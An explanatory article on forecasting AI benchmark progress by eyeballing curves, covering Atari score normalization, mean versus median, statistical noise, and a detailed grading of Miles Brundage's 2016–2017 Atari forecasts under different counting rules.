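# Extrapolating AI benchmark scores by eye: forecasts and results

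## Atari scores, and what their mean and median show

A common way to forecast AI progress is to plot past systems' scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems), extend the curve, and read off a value for a later date. Extrapolating by eye means extending the curve by visual judgement, without a fitted model or calculated error bars.

The best-documented trial of the method is by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who published forecasts of Atari scores in 2016 and 2017 and later graded them in public. He forecast the mean and median scores across several dozen games. Both depend on how a test game starts, how long an agent may train and which human player's scores are used for comparison. Readers who don't know these conventions can easily misread the curve of scores over time.

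### The Arcade Learning Environment

The scores come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that runs Atari 2600 games and lets a software agent play them. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) proposed it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test of general competence. The console dates from 1977 and its games are small, with 128 bytes of working memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and a joystick that allows 18 actions. The games include shooters, sports, puzzles and adventures, and their designers did not have AI experiments in mind, so they could not have built the games to favor a particular algorithm. The agent sees the screen, picks an action and receives any change in the game's score as its reward. Learning from such rewards by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

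Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others. Later researchers changed the set of games. DQN (deep Q-network), the DeepMind system that in 2015 learned to play many of the games from the screen image alone, had published scores on 49. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reported scores on those 49 and eight more, and these 57 games are now the usual set. The algorithm trains a new network from scratch on each game, using the same settings, so an Atari score describes a learning method rather than one trained player that can switch between 57 games.

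### From raw points to a percentage

Raw scores do not average sensibly. Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, earned 99.6 points on Boxing and about 827,000 on Atlantis in the tables of *Rainbow* (2017), and any plain average of the two is just the Atlantis score divided by two. Researchers therefore rescale each game by two reference points, the score of random play and the score of a human player:

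human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play scores 1.6 points, the human player 27.9 and DQN 303.9, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). DQN's normalized score is therefore (303.9 − 1.6) / (27.9 − 1.6) = 11.49, or 1,149%. The formula puts random play at 0% and the human player at 100%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score, and the formula sets no upper limit. Researchers still used it ten years later, for instance in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

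When the human and random scores are close, normalization turns small differences in points into large differences in percentage. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the human reference player loses by 15.5 points and random play loses by 18.6, so only 3.1 points separate 0% from 100%. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists two versions of DQN on this game, one losing by 18.1 points and the other by 15.6. Their normalized scores are 16% and 97%. Their scores also varied between test games, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.6 points, so luck in a single game can shift a score by as much as the whole gap between random play and the human.

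Forecasts of this kind usually concern the state of the art, meaning the best score that anyone has published by a given date under stated rules. One of the two rules that matter most is how a test game begins. The emulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorize a winning sequence of moves and replay it. Under no-op starts, the agent must first sit idle for a random number of moves, up to 30. Under human starts, it takes over from a position in a human's game, which demands more flexibility. The choice changes the results a lot. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scores 43% on Alien with no-op starts and 7% with human starts, while on Assault it scores 246% with no-op starts and 685% with human starts. Part of the difference arises because the human and random reference scores also change with the starting rule, so a curve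 that includes both kinds of start combines scores measured on different scales.

The other rule is the frame budget, the number of game frames on which an agent may train, per game. The standard budget is 200 million frames, which van Hasselt and colleagues say takes about a week on one graphics processor. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 39 days of continuous play. Training on more frames can raise the score a lot. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) had ten copies of their agent gather experience in parallel, for roughly 1.2 billion frames. The score on Asterix rose from 28,015 to 274,491 with the same number of learning updates.

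Some forecasts give a value, and others give a probability, such as an 80% chance that the median will pass some level by the end of the year. Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

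### Mean against median

Researchers report the mean (average) and median (middle value) of the 57 normalized scores. The two can give quite different impressions of the same agent, as an example with five invented games shows.

| Invented agent | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 60% | 110% | 150% | 300% | 128% | 110% |
| Runaway score on E | 20% | 60% | 110% | 150% | 7,000% | 1,468% | 110% |
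| Runaway on E, failure on A and B | 0% | 0% | 110% | 150% | 7,000% | 1,452% | 110% |

A very high score on one game raises the mean more than elevenfold but leaves the median unchanged. The third agent has learned nothing on two of the five games, and its median is still the same, because the median here depends only on the score on game C.

Schaul and colleagues' best agent had a mean score of 551% and a median of 128% over 57 Atari games with human starts. It scored 7,367% on Video Pinball, and they warned that the mean was "not a very reliable metric" because that single game dominated it. Video Pinball contributed 129 of the 551 percentage points (7,367 divided by 57). The mean over the other 56 games would be about 429%.

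The pinball score is so high because of how it is normalized. Random play beats the human reference player in this game, so the denominator of the formula is negative, and a strong agent would score far below zero. Schaul and colleagues followed earlier practice and took the absolute value of the denominator, which makes the agent's score positive but puts the human player at −100%. The largest entry in the mean therefore comes from a game in which a score of 100% does not represent human play.

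For someone extending a curve, such a game's effect on the slope matters more than its effect on the level. When Schaul and colleagues added their technique (replaying the most surprising experiences more often) to plain DQN, the mean over 49 games rose from 122% to 355%. Video Pinball rose from −5% to 4,042%, which accounts for about 83 of the 233 points gained. A single game can also make the rise in the mean smaller. One variant of the technique, added to the stronger Double DQN, lowered Video Pinball from 7,221% to 5,727%. That took 26 points off the mean, which still rose from 418% to 454%. A forecaster looking only at the plotted means would see a smaller improvement than the other 56 games had produced.

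None of this affects the median, but the median hides poor results on the hardest games. The agent with the 128% median beat the human reference on 33 of 57 games. On Montezuma's Revenge, a maze of rooms and ladders where points are rare, it did no better than random play. It reached 2% on Solaris, 10% on Yars' Revenge and 11% on Ms. Pac-Man. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order, so an agent could fail completely on the 28 games below it without lowering its median. For the same reason, progress on the hardest games doesn't show in the median, and it barely shows in the mean. Going from 0% to full human level on Montezuma's Revenge would add less than two points to an average of several hundred.

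### How uncertain one plotted point is

If researchers retrain the same algorithm with different random numbers for its initial network and early exploration, they will get a different score, so a dot on a chart is less exact than it looks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They took five algorithms on Atari 100k, a cut-down benchmark with 26 games and only two or three hours of play per game, and trained each one 100 times on every game. Then they repeatedly drew small batches from those 100 runs to see what a research group with three, five or ten runs would have reported.

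The sample median was biased as well as noisy, so even its long-run average differed from the true median. Suppose, for example, that three games have true scores of 90%, 100% and 200%, and only the middle score is noisy, coming out at 70% or 130% with equal chance. The median is then 130% when the noisy score is high and 90% when it is low, which averages to 110%, though the true median is 100%. More runs reduce both the noise and the bias. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, Agarwal and colleagues found that the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by about 36% of SPR's advantage over a rival. The bias varied in size and direction between algorithms, so no single correction would fix a table of results.

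They also tested how many runs a defensible comparison needs by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known amount. With medians, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement. Most published work uses three to ten runs, because five runs on about 50 games at the full frame budget take more than 1,000 days of processor time. Many points on the early Atari curve come from even fewer runs, since Schaul and colleagues and the Rainbow researchers trained only once per game.

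Agarwal and colleagues recommend error bars and a different average, the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose each invented agent in the table above had four identical runs per game, 20 scores in all. Dropping five at each end gives an interquartile mean of 107% for both the ordinary agent and the one with the runaway game, and 89% for the agent that fails on games A and B. The measure thus reflects the failures without being inflated by the runaway score. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it, with error bars, to published agents at the full 200 million frames, some well-known advances became hard to distinguish from their predecessors, and the ranking of the agents depended on the choice of average.

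The curve does reflect some real improvement. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. They scaled the scores between a minimum and a maximum for each game, so their percentages are not human-normalized. At the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, DQN's runs scored about 11%, 23% and 28%, and Rainbow's scored about 49%, 57% and 63%. Each agent varies widely from run to run, but a poor run of Rainbow still beats a good run of DQN. Two years of accumulated improvements are therefore much larger than the noise, but a gain of a few points from one record to the next may not be.

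Records tend to be too high because each is the highest of several noisy measurements. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculated the size of this effect to explain why some algorithms overestimate their future rewards. If m options are equally good, and the error in measuring each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e, the highest measurement exceeds the true value by e × (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. By the same formula, ten equally good algorithms, each measured to within 10 percentage points, would produce a "state of the art" about 8 points too high on average. A similar bias arises within a single study when researchers test the best snapshot from all of training, as Schaul's group and the Rainbow team did.

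Changes in the rules can matter as much as changes in the algorithms. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reviewed the different ways researchers ran the benchmark and recommended a common one. It proposed repeating the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time ("sticky actions"), which defeats memorized sequences. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these recommendations, and its median fell from 4.20% to 2.61% on a scale where 100% is the human world record. That loss is nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Scores also depend on the time limit. On easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, a 30-minute limit yields six times the score of a 5-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues think the highest Atlantis score in the literature, 2,311,815, is almost certainly a mistake, because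 no agent could reach it in the permitted half hour.

### What 100% does not mean

The "human" in "human-normalized" is a particular reference player, and not a very strong one. In the original 2012 paper, it was a beginner who had never used an Atari 2600, with scores averaged over five games, and Bellemare and colleagues said they were not trying to set an accurate human standard. Later work uses a different reference, which Toromanoff and colleagues still call a beginner's level. They compared it with the world records that enthusiasts have registered for 58 of the games. On the usual scale, those records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, while Rainbow has a median of roughly 200% and a mean of roughly 800%.

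They then rescaled the scores so that the world record was 100%. Their best agent, an extension of Rainbow, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record on four of the 58 games. One reason for the low scores is that the designers of many agents clip training rewards to between −1 and 1, so that the same learning settings suit every game. A large reward then counts no more than a small one, so in Bowling the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

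World records are a harsh standard. Very devoted players set them, often over sessions of several hours, and few people could come near them. An agent at 300% may well play better than most people. But the records show that on most Atari games the ceiling, meaning the highest score that the rules allow or that any player has reached, is far above 100%. It is therefore arbitrary for a forecaster to flatten the curve as it nears human level.

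An agent can score well on a game and still fail an altered version of it. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 games in 2020. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of their games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In a version of Pong, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. Pong agents tend to fail at this version because they have learned to judge the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

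Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people were also tested on. About 130 volunteers, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of those 15 games. The comparison somewhat favors people, since Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them while people could be expected to cope. Even after the drop, IMPALA's average over the wider set of altered games stayed above the human reference.

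## How a curve is extended by eye

On April 23, 2016, Brundage posted a chart on Twitter of the best mean and median Atari scores to date. He had extended each trend both as a straight line and as an exponential curve, and said that a serious version would include error bars. Four weeks later he used the median chart to forecast a score of roughly 190–250% by the end of the year, with no-op starts.

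Drawing such a chart takes a few minutes and half a dozen decisions, most of which a forecaster can easily make without noticing.

### From a set of scores to a forecast

The choice between mean and median scores for the vertical axis determines whether one game with an extremely high score can bend the curve. Forecasters give less thought to the horizontal axis and nearly always put the date there, which assumes that whatever raised scores in the past will keep growing at the same pace. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) argues that a proper model should treat hardware as a separate variable. It cites Katja Grace's analysis of several fields, in which better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware. On those figures, hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total gain. A curve extrapolated by date will keep rising even if the supply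 of computing power stops growing.

Next, the forecaster drops every score that was not a record when it appeared. A curve of records can never fall, so the forecast can't go below the current record. The plotted points also end at the latest record, so the chart doesn't show how long that record has stood unless the forecaster extends the curve flat to the present.

The record score depends on which systems are included. In a 2015 paper, Brundage recommends speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, because results depend on hardware, data and the amount of human tuning. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if systems tuned separately for each game are included. A forecast of 300% for the following year is double the lower figure but only a fifth above the higher one.

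The rules for which scores count can also change the apparent shape of the curve. Brundage added two new scores to the median chart, both from papers that DeepMind had submitted to the same conference. One fell roughly at the bottom of his 190–250% range and the other roughly at the top. He reasoned that only the higher one counted, since he was forecasting the best score, and he began to lean towards exponential growth. Judging by the figures in his later review, the higher score probably came from a system tuned separately for each game. A rule excluding such systems would have removed that score and much of the reason for preferring the exponential.

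To draw the line, the forecaster decides how many early points to take into account and which scale to use. On an ordinary axis, a linear trend is straight and an exponential one bends upwards. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up the page multiplies the score by the same amount, the exponential trend is straight and the linear one flattens out. Continuing a straight line therefore predicts linear growth on an ordinary axis and exponential growth on a logarithmic one.

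The forecaster draws a straight line and an exponential curve, and assumes that future scores will fall between them. Steady linear growth is then the pessimistic case, and the range excludes both a slowdown and growth faster than the exponential curve drawn. Brundage did warn that scores might level off before the end of 2017. He thought that someone with detailed knowledge of the 57 games could work out a rough upper limit, but he had not tried.

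The wording of the range matters too. The forecast of May 2016 began with a condition, "if Atari AI prog. is fairly predictable", and gave no probability. Read strictly, it could not fail, because a score of 400% would have shown that progress was unpredictable, not that the forecast was wrong. The forecasts for the end of 2017 were much better worded. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median would lie between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would lie between 400% and 500%. Together these imply a 20% chance of a score between 300% and 400% and a 20% chance of one outside the range. He did not divide that last 20% between scores below 300% and scores above 500%, so a stall and a surge count as the same miss, although they would mean opposite things for anyone relying on the forecast.

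For the mean, he gave a range of 1,500–4,000%, with 60% confidence. He was less confident in this range than in his range for the median, even though it was wider: the top was 2.7 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for the median. That is sensible, because a single game can dominate the mean.

The 80% figure cannot be derived from the chart. Brundage later explained that he had extended the trends on a graph and "eyeballed it", and that 300–500% had seemed reasonably conservative. He also found that he had left some terms of the forecasts unspecified. In particular, he had set no limit on computing power, which mattered when he graded them.

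### Three curves with the same past

The curves that forecasters draw mostly belong to three families. With t for time, they are:

linear: score = a + b × t

exponential: score = a × g^t

logistic: score = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

The linear curve starts at a and gains b points every period. The exponential curve starts at a and is multiplied by g every period, so its doubling time is ln 2 / ln g periods. The logistic curve is S-shaped and climbs towards a ceiling L. It is steepest at time m, when it is halfway to the ceiling, and k sets how sharply it rises.

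A logistic curve can look exponential or linear over part of its range. Far below its ceiling, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula reduces to L × e^(k × (t − m)), which is exponential growth by a factor of e^k per period. Around its midpoint, the curve is nearly straight, with a slope of k × L / 4. Someone with data from only one of these stretches can't tell from the data that the curve will level off.

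An invented series shows how little past scores can determine which curve is right. Suppose a benchmark's record score, taken every six months, is 100%, 118%, 142%, 160% and then 186%. The table gives the curve from each family that fits these points, with the logistic ceiling set at 250%.

| Step | Record | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 101% | 98% |
| 1 | 118% | 120% | 118% | 120% |
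| 2 | 142% | 141% | 138% | 142% |
| 3 | 160% | 163% | 161% | 164% |
| 4 | 186% | 184% | 188% | 183% |
| 6 | | 227% | 256% | 212% |
| 8 | | 270% | 349% | 230% |
| 10 | | 312% | 475% | 240% |

Over the five known data points, the curves never differ by more than 5 percentage points, and each typically misses the data by 2 or 3. That is less than the roughly 8 points that noise alone added to the record in the earlier example of ten equally good algorithms. One year after the last data point (step 6), the highest and lowest curves are 44 points apart. The gap grows to 118 points after two years and 235 after three.

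A forecaster who followed Brundage's procedure would take the linear and exponential values as the ends of the range, giving 227–256% for step 6 and 270–349% for step 8. The logistic curve, with its ceiling of 250%, falls below both ranges. With the ceiling raised to 500%, it fits the five points slightly better than any curve in the table and reaches about 292% at step 8, above the straight line. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, and five points on the lower part of an S-curve give almost no information about where the ceiling is. On Atari, where the world records are so far above 100%, a forecaster could have defended a very wide range of ceilings.

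New data would help a forecaster choose between the exponential curve and the straight line. At step 6 the exponential curve is already 29 points higher, a gap that is hard to mistake for noise, but by then it is too late to forecast step 6.

### How people draw and continue lines

People fitting a straight line by eye place it slightly differently than a statistics program does. Mosteller and colleagues tested this in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines* (1981). They gave students four scatterplots and a transparent sheet etched with a straight line, and asked them to lay the line where it fitted best. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas repeated the test on a computer in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* (2022). Their 35 volunteers used a mouse to draw trends through 131 plots of 30 points each, and could draw curves if they liked.

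Both studies compared the drawn lines with two calculated ones. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, which is the right choice for predicting a score from a date. The principal axis minimizes the distances at right angles to the line. When the points are scattered, the principal axis is steeper, and people's lines came closer to it. In the noisiest of Robinson and colleagues' four settings, the true slope was −0.70. If the points spread evenly across the chart, the principal axis has a slope of about −0.80, which is 14% too steep. With little noise, the two calculated lines nearly coincide and the bias mostly disappears.

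Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) got a similar result with a different task, in which people tilted a line on a screen until it matched the trend of a scatterplot. According to Robinson and colleagues' summary, people always chose slopes that were too steep, whether the trend went up or down, and the error grew with the noise and the number of points.

In the 1981 experiment, the students' lines passed close to the center of the data, so the error from a wrong slope would be small there and grow as the line was extended. A straight line drawn 14% too steep through the invented series would give about 288% at step 8, where regression gives 270%. The actual bias would be smaller because the invented points have little scatter. Some of Mosteller's students also tended slightly to draw steeper lines on all four plots, and others shallower ones. Averaging several people's lines should therefore help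 somewhat, but averaging several lines by the same person would not remove that person's tendency.

These experiments are only partly relevant to benchmark forecasts. The participants drew lines through existing points but did not extend the lines. Robinson and colleagues also recruited partly through online forums about data visualization, whose members probably read charts better than most people. A record curve has far fewer than 30 points and often isn't straight.

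When people continue a trend beyond the data, though, they tend to make it too shallow. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) found that people asked to continue an exponentially growing series fall well short of the true values. Harvey and Reimers (2013) studied the related tendency to flatten a trend when extending it. A forecaster might thus draw too steep a line through noisy scores and then bend it down too far when continuing it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Plotting an exponential curve from its formula alongside the straight line gives some protection, because the forecaster no longer has to imagine how fast the curve grows.

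Judgment can still be useful. Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1985) found that judgmental extrapolation was about as accurate as statistical methods on real series. This was more because the statistical methods could extract little from short, noisy histories than because people are especially good at drawing lines.

### Judgment against formal models

Brundage reviewed research on technology forecasting for his 2015 paper, before he drew any Atari charts. Citing Carie Mullins's 2012 review of old forecasts, he reports that short-term forecasts generally do better than long-term ones and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones. For AI specifically, he cites Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2014) for the claim that predictions based on a model generally do better than those based on intuition. Extrapolation by eye is quantitative, and it is short-term if the forecaster looks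 only a year ahead. It falls between model and intuition, because the forecaster starts from data but chooses the curve by feel.

The same paper gives some support for drawing an exponential. Brundage cites a 2013 study which found that a simple exponential trend fits the improvement of many technologies surprisingly well. But he adds that it is often hard to find the right measure of progress, or to work out what drives it. The technologies in such studies tend to have a more natural unit than an average of 57 game scores, such as the cost of a watt of solar power.

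A forecast is easier to check when it predicts a number. On the same list as his Atari ranges, Brundage gave a 70% chance that "something really impressive" would happen in transfer learning, the use of skills from one task to learn another. He listed several things that would qualify, including keynote talks, wide media coverage or the agreement of seven experts out of ten, but a year later he had to ask a specialist whether anything had. He could check the median Atari score against published tables. He still had to make a judgment about computing power, but everyone could see what that judgment was about. Brundage concluded that his forecasts had been most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers.

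Speed is another advantage. A forecaster can redraw a ten-minute chart whenever a new record appears, and a critic can object to a particular dot or line without understanding any code. The forecaster can also move the line to account for facts that a fitted curve leaves out, for example that two recent techniques have not yet been combined, or that a benchmark's remaining tasks are much harder than the ones already solved.

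The same freedom is the method's main weakness. In the invented series, an enthusiast can defend 349% at step 8 and a skeptic can defend 230% from the same five dots, because the method has no rule for choosing a curve. When a forecaster moves the line because of private knowledge, a reader cannot tell how much of the change reflects knowledge and how much reflects hope. The lines also come without any measure of how far past trends have strayed from similar lines. Brundage recognized this and pointed to a technique for calculating error bars from the past variability of technological progress.

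In June 2025, the blogger dynomight argued in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that people trust mathematical forecasts too easily, because the mathematics hides guesses that would look arbitrary if stated openly. Dynomight thinks a model is worth building when a system, such as the climate, follows well-understood rules that interact in ways too complicated to work through in one's head. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't follow such rules, so dynomight would trust a talented forecaster who notes that the number has risen by nine in 80 years, guesses about 18 for 2105, and then adjusts for recent events.

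The essay criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) could plausibly arrive as early as 2027. One of the forecast's models extrapolates the time horizon, which the research organization METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters looked for the date when systems would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people somewhere between a month and ten years. Their model has no separate variables for money, computing power and algorithms. It essentially predicts how fast a single number goes up, and dynomight sees little point in elaborate mathematics for that. But the essay doesn't mention one advantage of a written formula. Anyone can change an assumption, rerun the formula and see how much the answer changes,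 which isn't possible with a line someone else drew by hand.

### Fifty curves instead of two

The essay proposes a way to extend curves by hand that also accounts for uncertainty. dynomight drew 50 curves from the METR points, each showing a future that seemed plausible. Some continued the recent acceleration, and others slowed down as spending on AI stopped growing. If the curves are treated as equally likely, the probability of crossing a threshold by a given year is the share of curves that have crossed it by then. For example, if 20 of the 50 have crossed it by 2032, the forecast for 2032 is 40%. The results were as follows, with years in decimals.

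| | One-month tasks | One-year tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| 50th percentile | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |
| Share of curves that get there by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |

Drawing many possible curves by eye removes several assumptions hidden in a straight line or an exponential. The curves can flatten, speed up, or do both in turn, so the forecast no longer treats linear growth as the worst case. The probability comes from counting curves, and a reader who disagrees can ask why only a few level off before 2030. dynomight values the exercise mainly because it forces forecasters to make their assumptions explicit, whether or not the curves are any good.

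The table's percentiles must cover only the curves that reach each threshold, because its 10th percentile for ten-year tasks comes slightly before the one for one-year tasks, and no rising curve can reach ten years before it reaches one. This hardly matters for one-month tasks, which 47 of the 50 curves reach. Only 27 curves reach ten-year tasks, and the 50th percentile of 2037.7 is the middle of those 27. Half of all 50 curves have reached ten-year tasks only when the 25th of those 27 does, which is after the group's 90th percentile and therefore after 2045. Someone who took 2037 as the even-odds date for ten-year tasks would be at least seven years too early by the forecaster's own curves.

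Fifty curves are also too few to represent a 1% chance, since each one carries 2% of the probability. People also like variety, so they are tempted to spread the curves evenly over everything that could happen, which gives unlikely futures too much weight and likely ones too little. A forecaster who believes that fast progress has a 30% chance should draw 15 steep curves, many of them nearly the same, but this starts to feel pointless after the second or third. Hiding the earlier curves while drawing each new one should help. It can't correct mistaken beliefs, because the curves only record what the forecaster already believes.

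## The 2016 and 2017 Atari forecasts and their results

Brundage made four numerical forecasts of the best Atari score, one in May 2016 and three in January 2017. He graded all four as right or about right.

| Date of forecast | Score | Range for the end of that year | Confidence | Best score he counted | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2016 | Median, no-op starts | 190–250% | none given | about 250% | about right |
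| January 4, 2017 | Median | 300–500% | 80% | 434% | true |
| January 4, 2017 | Median | 400–500% | 60% | 434% | true |
| January 4, 2017 | Mean | 1,500–4,000% | 60% | above 1,500% | true |

These verdicts depend on which results count as records. Under other defensible rules, every one of the four forecasts fails.

### The 2016 forecast

Brundage called his 2016 range "about right" in January 2017. A year later, he explained that by "Atari score" he meant a single algorithm's score with the same settings on every game. That definition excludes his figure of about 250%, which was for systems tuned to each game. The remaining figure of about 150% is 40 points below the bottom of his range, so the forecast was wrong.

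The 250% comes from UNREAL, a DeepMind agent that practices extra tasks, such as predicting its next reward, while it learns a game. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) tested 50 random combinations of two training settings on each of the 57 games. This is a big advantage, because different games suit different settings and the best of 50 runs is partly the luckiest. By the earlier formula for the highest of several noisy measurements, the best of 50 equally good runs overstates their true level by 96% of the largest possible error.

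The starting rule causes another problem. Brundage had forecast the score with no-op starts. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists UNREAL at 250% with human starts and 331% with no-op starts, so the score that seemed to confirm the forecast was a human-start score. With no-op starts, UNREAL was 81 percentage points above the top of Brundage's range. He probably had no way of knowing this at the time. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, a study of how much training data agents need, had to take UNREAL's no-op score from the 2018 paper.

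With no-op starts, the forecast was too high if tuned agents are excluded and too low if they are included. It looks right only when compared with a tuned agent's score under the other starting rule.

Excluding the tuned results, the record hardly rose in 2016. In November of that year, the UNREAL researchers still named Prioritized Dueling as one of the state-of-the-art agents. It combines Schaul and colleagues' replay technique with a network that, according to *Rainbow*, estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. Horgan and colleagues give it a median of 172% with no-op starts. C51, which appeared in July 2017, reached 178%. With human starts, C51 scored 125%, slightly below the 128% that Schaul and colleagues had reported in their 2015 paper.

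Dorner found the same stall in data efficiency. C51 improved only marginally on an agent published more than a year and a half earlier. Dorner suggests that researchers may have used up most of the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea. C51's new idea was to learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. Other researchers quickly refined the technique, and in October 2017 Rainbow reached 223% by combining it with five other improvements to DQN.

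Brundage's January 2017 chart did not show this stall because its latest record was UNREAL's score. If he had left out tuned agents, the curve would have been flat for about a year.

### Ape-X and the median forecasts for 2017

Rainbow's 223% was well short of 300%. Brundage marked both median forecasts as true because of Ape-X, a DeepMind system with a median of 434%.

Ape-X splits the work of learning a game among many processors. In the main Atari experiment, 360 "actors", each on one processor core, play separate copies of the same game. They use the same neural network but make random moves at different rates, so some explore widely and others play almost as well as they can. Each actor calculates how surprising its recent steps were and sends them to a shared memory, which holds about two million steps. A single "learner" on a graphics processor draws mainly surprising steps from this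 memory and uses them to adjust the network. The actors copy the updated network about every three seconds.

Together the actors produce about 12,500 steps of new experience a second, more than the roughly 9,700 the learner can process. Horgan and colleagues used only some of Rainbow's components, so their learning rule is simpler. Most of the gain came from the amount and variety of play.

Whether the 434% score is enough to judge the forecasts depends on the starting rule, the date of publication and the resources an agent may use. Ape-X scored 434% with no-op starts and 358% with human starts. The lower score is inside the 300–500% range but outside the 400–500% one. Brundage specified no-op starts in 2016 but gave no starting rule in 2017. He probably meant the same rule again, although the latest record on his chart was a human-start score.

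Brundage quoted Ape-X's 434% in his review on January 4, 2018, so the figure was public within four days of the end of 2017 at the latest, and most likely before. Dorner dates Ape-X to March 2018, when the preprint came out, which would put it outside the forecast period. But Horgan and colleagues had already submitted the paper to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that posted submissions on a public website. The call for papers, ICLR's *Conference Track*, set a deadline of October 27, 2017. Authors could revise their papers between November 27 and January 5, so the 434% may have come in with a revision.

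The difference in resources matters more. Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames per game, which is 12 years of continuous play and 114 times the standard number. It used 376 processor cores and one graphics processor for five days per game, while Rainbow used one graphics processor for ten days. Ape-X's actors produced about 50,000 frames a second, so they generated as many frames as Rainbow's entire training run in a little over an hour.

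Dorner's appendix also lists Ape-X among the agents with separate settings for each game, which would disqualify it under Brundage's definition. This seems to be an error, because Horgan and colleagues state that they did no per-game tuning, and the note about such tuning in their results table applies only to UNREAL.

The table below grades the two median forecasts under several rules. The last column gives the average Brier score of the pair.

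| Results that count | Best median | 300–500% (80% confidence) | 400–500% (60% confidence) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings on all games, no-op starts | Ape-X, 434% | true | true | 0.10 |
| Same settings on all games, human starts | Ape-X, 358% | true | false | 0.20 |
| Same settings, 200 million frames, no-op starts | Rainbow, 223% | false | false | 0.50 |
| Same settings, 200 million frames, human starts | Rainbow, 153% | false | false | 0.50 |
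| Tuning allowed, up to 250 million frames, no-op starts | UNREAL, 331% | true | false | 0.20 |

UNREAL, in the last row, dates from November 2016. If tuned agents count, the median was therefore already above 300% when Brundage gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500% a year later, and his forecast would have been right without any progress in 2017.

For the mean, Brundage relied on a different paper, which reported scores above 1,500% after 300 million frames per game. The best mean had therefore passed the bottom of his range. The forecast may well have been right, but he didn't show that the best mean was below 4,000%, the top of the range. He noted that several recent papers with high medians didn't report a mean, and that their means were probably very high.

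### Bellemare's objection

Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, lead author on the paper that introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, to help him grade the forecasts. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results available. But he objected that such systems use far more computing power than earlier ones, so comparing their scores is "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than technical progress. He believed that all three score forecasts would be false if one compared agents with equal computing power, though there had been significant progress on each measure.

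Brundage replied that the forecasts were true as he had stated them, because he had set no limit on computing power. He accepted that readers who didn't know about the extra resources might overestimate the progress. He also thought Rainbow might have passed 300% with longer training or a few more additions, but nobody had tested this.

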